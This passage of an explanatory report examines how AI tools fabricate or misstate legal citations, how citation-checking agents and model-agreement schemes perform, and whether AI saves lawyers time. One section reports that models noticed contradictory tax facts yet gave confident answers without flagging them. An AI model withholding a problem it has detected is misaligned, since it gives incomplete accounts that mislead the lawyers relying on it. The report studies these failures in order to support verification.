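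$$1 - (1 - 0.0657)^{20} \approx 0.74$$

At a rate of 1.23 per cent, 22 per cent of briefs would contain a fabrication. Fabrications probably cluster, because some topics are harder for a model than others. If so, fewer briefs would contain any, but those that did would contain more on average.

The prompts came from situations where AI had already failed, so ordinary research requests may produce fewer fabrications. But the count leaves out real cases cited for points they do not support. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones than GPT-3.5 did. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases but fabricated the fewest, so obscurity alone cannot explain the increase.

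The researchers conclude from these results that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one company's free models, and OpenAI has released several newer ones since. Charlotin's count of court decisions, which fell from quarter to quarter in 2026, suggests otherwise. Still, a lawyer cannot assume that a new model fabricates less than the one before it, since the newer GPT-5.1 fabricated more than GPT-4o.

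### An agent that checks citations

The Princeton researchers also built a benchmark to test whether AI could do the checking. It has 1,300 short texts containing 1,107 errors of five kinds. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

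| Error | How it arose in the benchmark | Number | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | A reference to a law report that does not exist | 158 | 100% |
| Mismatched name | One real case's name with another's reference | 189 | 100% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same opinion | 177 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 167 | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | A changed holding, or a wrong one from a language model | 416 | 83.2% |

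The last column comes from a test on 390 of the texts, in which GPT-5 ran as an agent with up to 30 steps per text. It could look up citations in CourtListener, open and search opinions, and search the web, and it kept a record of the citations it had confirmed. It found 84.4 per cent of all the errors, compared with 58.2 per cent without tools.

The paper's summary gives this recall and an F1 of 55.0 per cent, which together determine the precision:

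$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.550} \approx 0.41$$

The full results confirm this, with a precision of 40.8 per cent. Roughly three out of five flags were therefore false alarms.

The number of false alarms per brief is easier for a lawyer to use. If the test set had its proportional share of the errors, about 332, the agent found 280 of them and raised about 400 false alarms on about 1,350 citations. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would get about 12 false alarms. The best probe for invented entities would raise only about four, but it would miss three in ten invented cases, while the agent missed none in the test. Judging by the percentages, the test contained about 90 nonexistent or mismatched cases, so the agent's true miss rate for these could be as high as 3 per cent.

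Some false alarms come from gaps in the free data. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, flagged 65.9 per cent of them, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 33 of them (25 per cent), so most of its false alarms had other causes. The free data also lacks page numbers for many cases, and only Westlaw and LexisNexis have them.

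Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. Its precision was much higher, at 76.1 per cent, but its recall was only 62.8 per cent. It had the highest F1 score in the study, 68.8 per cent, yet missed about one in six mismatched names and nearly all the wrong page numbers. A lawyer trying to avoid sanctions would do better with GPT-5, despite its false alarms, or with an ordinary database lookup, which can catch nonexistent and mismatched cases without a language model.

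The agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. One lawyer had misspelled the name of the Supreme Court case *Fuentes v. Shevin*, and another had quoted "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". This suggests that such tools would be useful as an extra check after a person has reviewed the brief.

Longer documents would be harder. The texts typically had two citations, and GPT-5 needed about 15 steps per text. It ran out of steps on 29.5 per cent of the texts. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

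### Whether the case supports the point

A lookup shows whether a case exists, and a text search shows whether a quotation appears in it, but deciding whether the case supports the argument takes judgment. Lawyers often get this wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that, in October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. That month, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

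*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should measure whether the cited authority supports the claim. A case may support a claim in one state but not in another, or may have supported it until a higher court changed the law. Measuring support is better than checking only that the case exists, but establishing the correct answers takes much more work.

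Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in brackets, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used language models to write 3,396 such explanations for recent decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter were accurate. Half contradicted the decision, for instance by reversing the outcome or crediting the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. The rest added something not in the decision, such as a precedent it never cites or a plausible procedural detail.

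Seven models received the full text of each decision and had to sort the explanations into these three groups. Their accuracy ranged from 81 to 97 per cent. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash did best, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to collect the examples they based the explanations on. Across all seven, the models classed 4.3 per cent of the contradicted explanations as supported, but 15.4 per cent of those that added something. The worst model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted almost half of the additions.

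In the hardest cases, the models seemed to rely on legal knowledge from outside the decision. One decision mentions a violation of a numbered section of New York's traffic law, and the explanation described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Most models accepted this description. Demir and Canbaz count that as an error because the words do not appear in the decision, but many lawyers would also accept the description, since the section covers that offence. Relying on outside knowledge would be dangerous if the explanation stated a rule that was good law but that the cited court had never applied.

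Only eight explanations fooled all seven models, which suggests that a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. Demir tested this idea with CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice test on holdings. He replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar one from another case, and added "none of these" as an option to every question.

When the correct holding was missing, ordinary language models still picked one of the others in 38 to 86 per cent of questions. Among models current in October 2026, the rate was 37.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 67.1 for GPT-6 Luna and 81.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the leading models may do better. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1 per cent of the questions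 with no correct holding, but also answered "none of these" to 26.2 per cent of the questions that had one.

He then accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model from Perplexity agreed with it, and sent the rest to a person.

| | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations per hundred questions but causes 9.7 more needless reviews. It is therefore worth using if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless review, and in a court filing it does far more. The person would have more to read than the table shows, because Demir counts a review as needless only if the correct holding was there to find.

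Still, almost one answer in ten was wrong even when both models had to agree. Neither model was given the cited case, only a passage from the opinion that cited it. Agreement between models is thus no closer to reading the authority than the chatbot checks of Mostafavi's brief were in *Noland*. Demir accepts that lawyers must still read what they cite, and suggests using disagreements between the models to decide what to read first.

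### Authority that the tool left out

The errors of omission that Williams describes affect legal research as well as contract summaries. A lawyer can read every case cited in a brief, confirm every quotation and holding, and still not know that a relevant case is missing. A New York judge whom Williams cites complains of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, which can omit appellate decisions that bind the court. If the lawyer knows of the missing decision and it is directly adverse, leaving it out can also breach Rule 3.3.

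Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission "even in principle". This is slightly too strong. A specialist may notice that the leading case is missing, and the cases the tool found will often cite the ones it missed. But both checks rely on knowledge from outside the output, and following up the citations already repeats part of the research.

A second, separate search can give a rough estimate of how many relevant cases are missing, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a tool finds eight relevant cases and a lawyer's own search finds six, five of which are on both lists. The lawyer found five of the tool's eight, or 62.5 per cent, which suggests that the lawyer's six are about 62.5 per cent of all the relevant cases and that the total is about 9.6. The two searches together found nine, so there is probably at most one more. The estimate assumes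 that the searches are independent, but in practice both will tend to find famous cases and miss obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low.

A test can measure a tool's omissions accurately only if its list of correct answers is complete, and even the Department of Labor's list had gaps. It included ten states with self-employment assistance for unemployed people. STARA found nine of them and five others, which Afane and colleagues confirmed belonged on the list. After they made such corrections throughout the list, STARA's measured accuracy rose from 83 to 92 per cent. They mainly checked STARA's apparent errors, so the corrected figure is not comparable with those for Westlaw and LexisNexis, some of whose apparent errors may also have been correct.

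Omissions are easier to find in a summary of a single document than in an answer to a question of law, where the missing case could be anywhere in the law reports. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) aims to show reviewers what a summary of a deposition, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial, leaves out and what it states without support. The transcript contains everything the summary could have included, so software can list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the summary.

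### Whether internal evidence could help

Misstated holdings and omissions are where ordinary checks are weakest, so internal evidence would be most valuable there.

When checking for a misstated holding, a lawyer would want to know whether an automatic checker's verdict of "supported" came from the opinion or from the model's memory. Tracing the model's circuits could, in principle, show this. An easier test is to delete the supporting paragraph from the opinion and run the checker again. If the verdict is still "supported", it did not depend on that paragraph. Neither method would show whether the model had understood the paragraph, which a lawyer can check by reading it.

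A model may also detect a problem without mentioning it in its answer. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six models tax cases with contradictory facts, such as a couple who "file jointly" in one sentence and "file separately" in another. The models could decline to answer, but the four that were most accurate on ordinary cases usually calculated the tax anyway, and in 63 to 76 per cent of the contradictory cases they gave the same answer as for the original case. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions.

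A probe might have picked up the contradiction from the activations while the model was calculating. Asking a second question recovered most of that information, and anyone with access to the chatbot can ask one. The second question also caused some false alarms, which lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by up to about 5 percentage points.

Internal evidence could help detect omissions if the missing material was in the model's input. As Zhang and Ashley suggest, a developer could check whether the model's activations represent a fact from the client's file that the model's summary leaves out. But if the search component never retrieved a case, the activations contain nothing from that case's text. The model might recall the case from training, but it is most likely to recall famous cases, which the lawyer is also most likely to know.

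Many of these errors may also start outside the language model. Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two search methods on the same data protection questions, and found an unsupported claim in 20 per cent of answers with one method and 36 per cent with the other. An account of GPT-5's circuits would not explain why the search software returned one passage rather than another. The vendor can examine that software directly, and customers can test it with questions whose leading cases they already know.

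### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. He bases this on the technology's lack of transparency and its disconnection from reality, and on lawyers' overriding duties of honesty to the court. He describes the paradox as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Above the Law, a legal news site, endorses the paradox and quotes his conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's value to legal practice.

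*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, rejects Yuvaraj's argument. It argues that checking is part of the job, since lawyers have always checked the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes, relies on outdated studies, judges AI by general chatbots that nobody should use for legal research, and overlooks how often people make mistakes.

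A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replied in the comments that an invented case can take a long time to rule out because no search will find it, a problem that does not arise with textbooks or conventional databases. The lawyer added that checking is as much about what AI omits as about what it includes.

How much time AI saves depends largely on what the lawyer would have done without it. Suppose AI saves six hours of drafting on a brief that cites 20 cases, and each case takes 15 minutes to read, or five hours in total. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate, about 1.3 of the 20 cases are fabricated, and ruling out and replacing each one takes half an hour, which adds about 40 minutes. A lawyer who would have read 20 new cases anyway still saves more than five hours. A lawyer who would have reused authorities already read for an earlier brief has five extra hours of reading and saves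 only about 20 minutes.

Slaw also claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite. If so, the reading will feel to them like extra work created by AI, even though they already had a duty to do it.

Law Journal Newsletters (2026) takes the sensible middle position that checking is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. The tool's design also matters. In the Los Angeles trial on debt cases, the assistant that quoted its sources saved law students about a quarter of their time, even counting the time spent checking its recommendations. This is only one trial on one kind of case, but it measured the time that Yuvaraj and his critic argue about.

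When a filer does not check citations, the opponent, the law clerks and the judge have to. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to bring more filings, each with more citations, so total checking could grow even if models fabricated fewer citations. The effort of checking also depends on access to the law. A Canadian tribunal could tell a litigant that checking a case takes "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free database. An American without a lawyer has CourtListener, which is incomplete and does not show whether a case is still good law.

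The paradox is most convincing for omissions, because a full check means doing the research again. Williams lists the choices a lawyer has when checking takes a lot of work: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts that are easy to check, redo the work in full, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. A lawyer with 2,000 contract summaries can at least estimate that risk by checking a random sample. A lawyer researching a single legal question can't do this, but can use AI to add to a conventional search instead of replacing it. Any extra case the AI finds takes a few minutes to read, and if the AI misses one, the lawyer is no worse off than without it. The New York City Bar's 2024 opinion similarly advises lawyers to supplement AI-generated research with their own.
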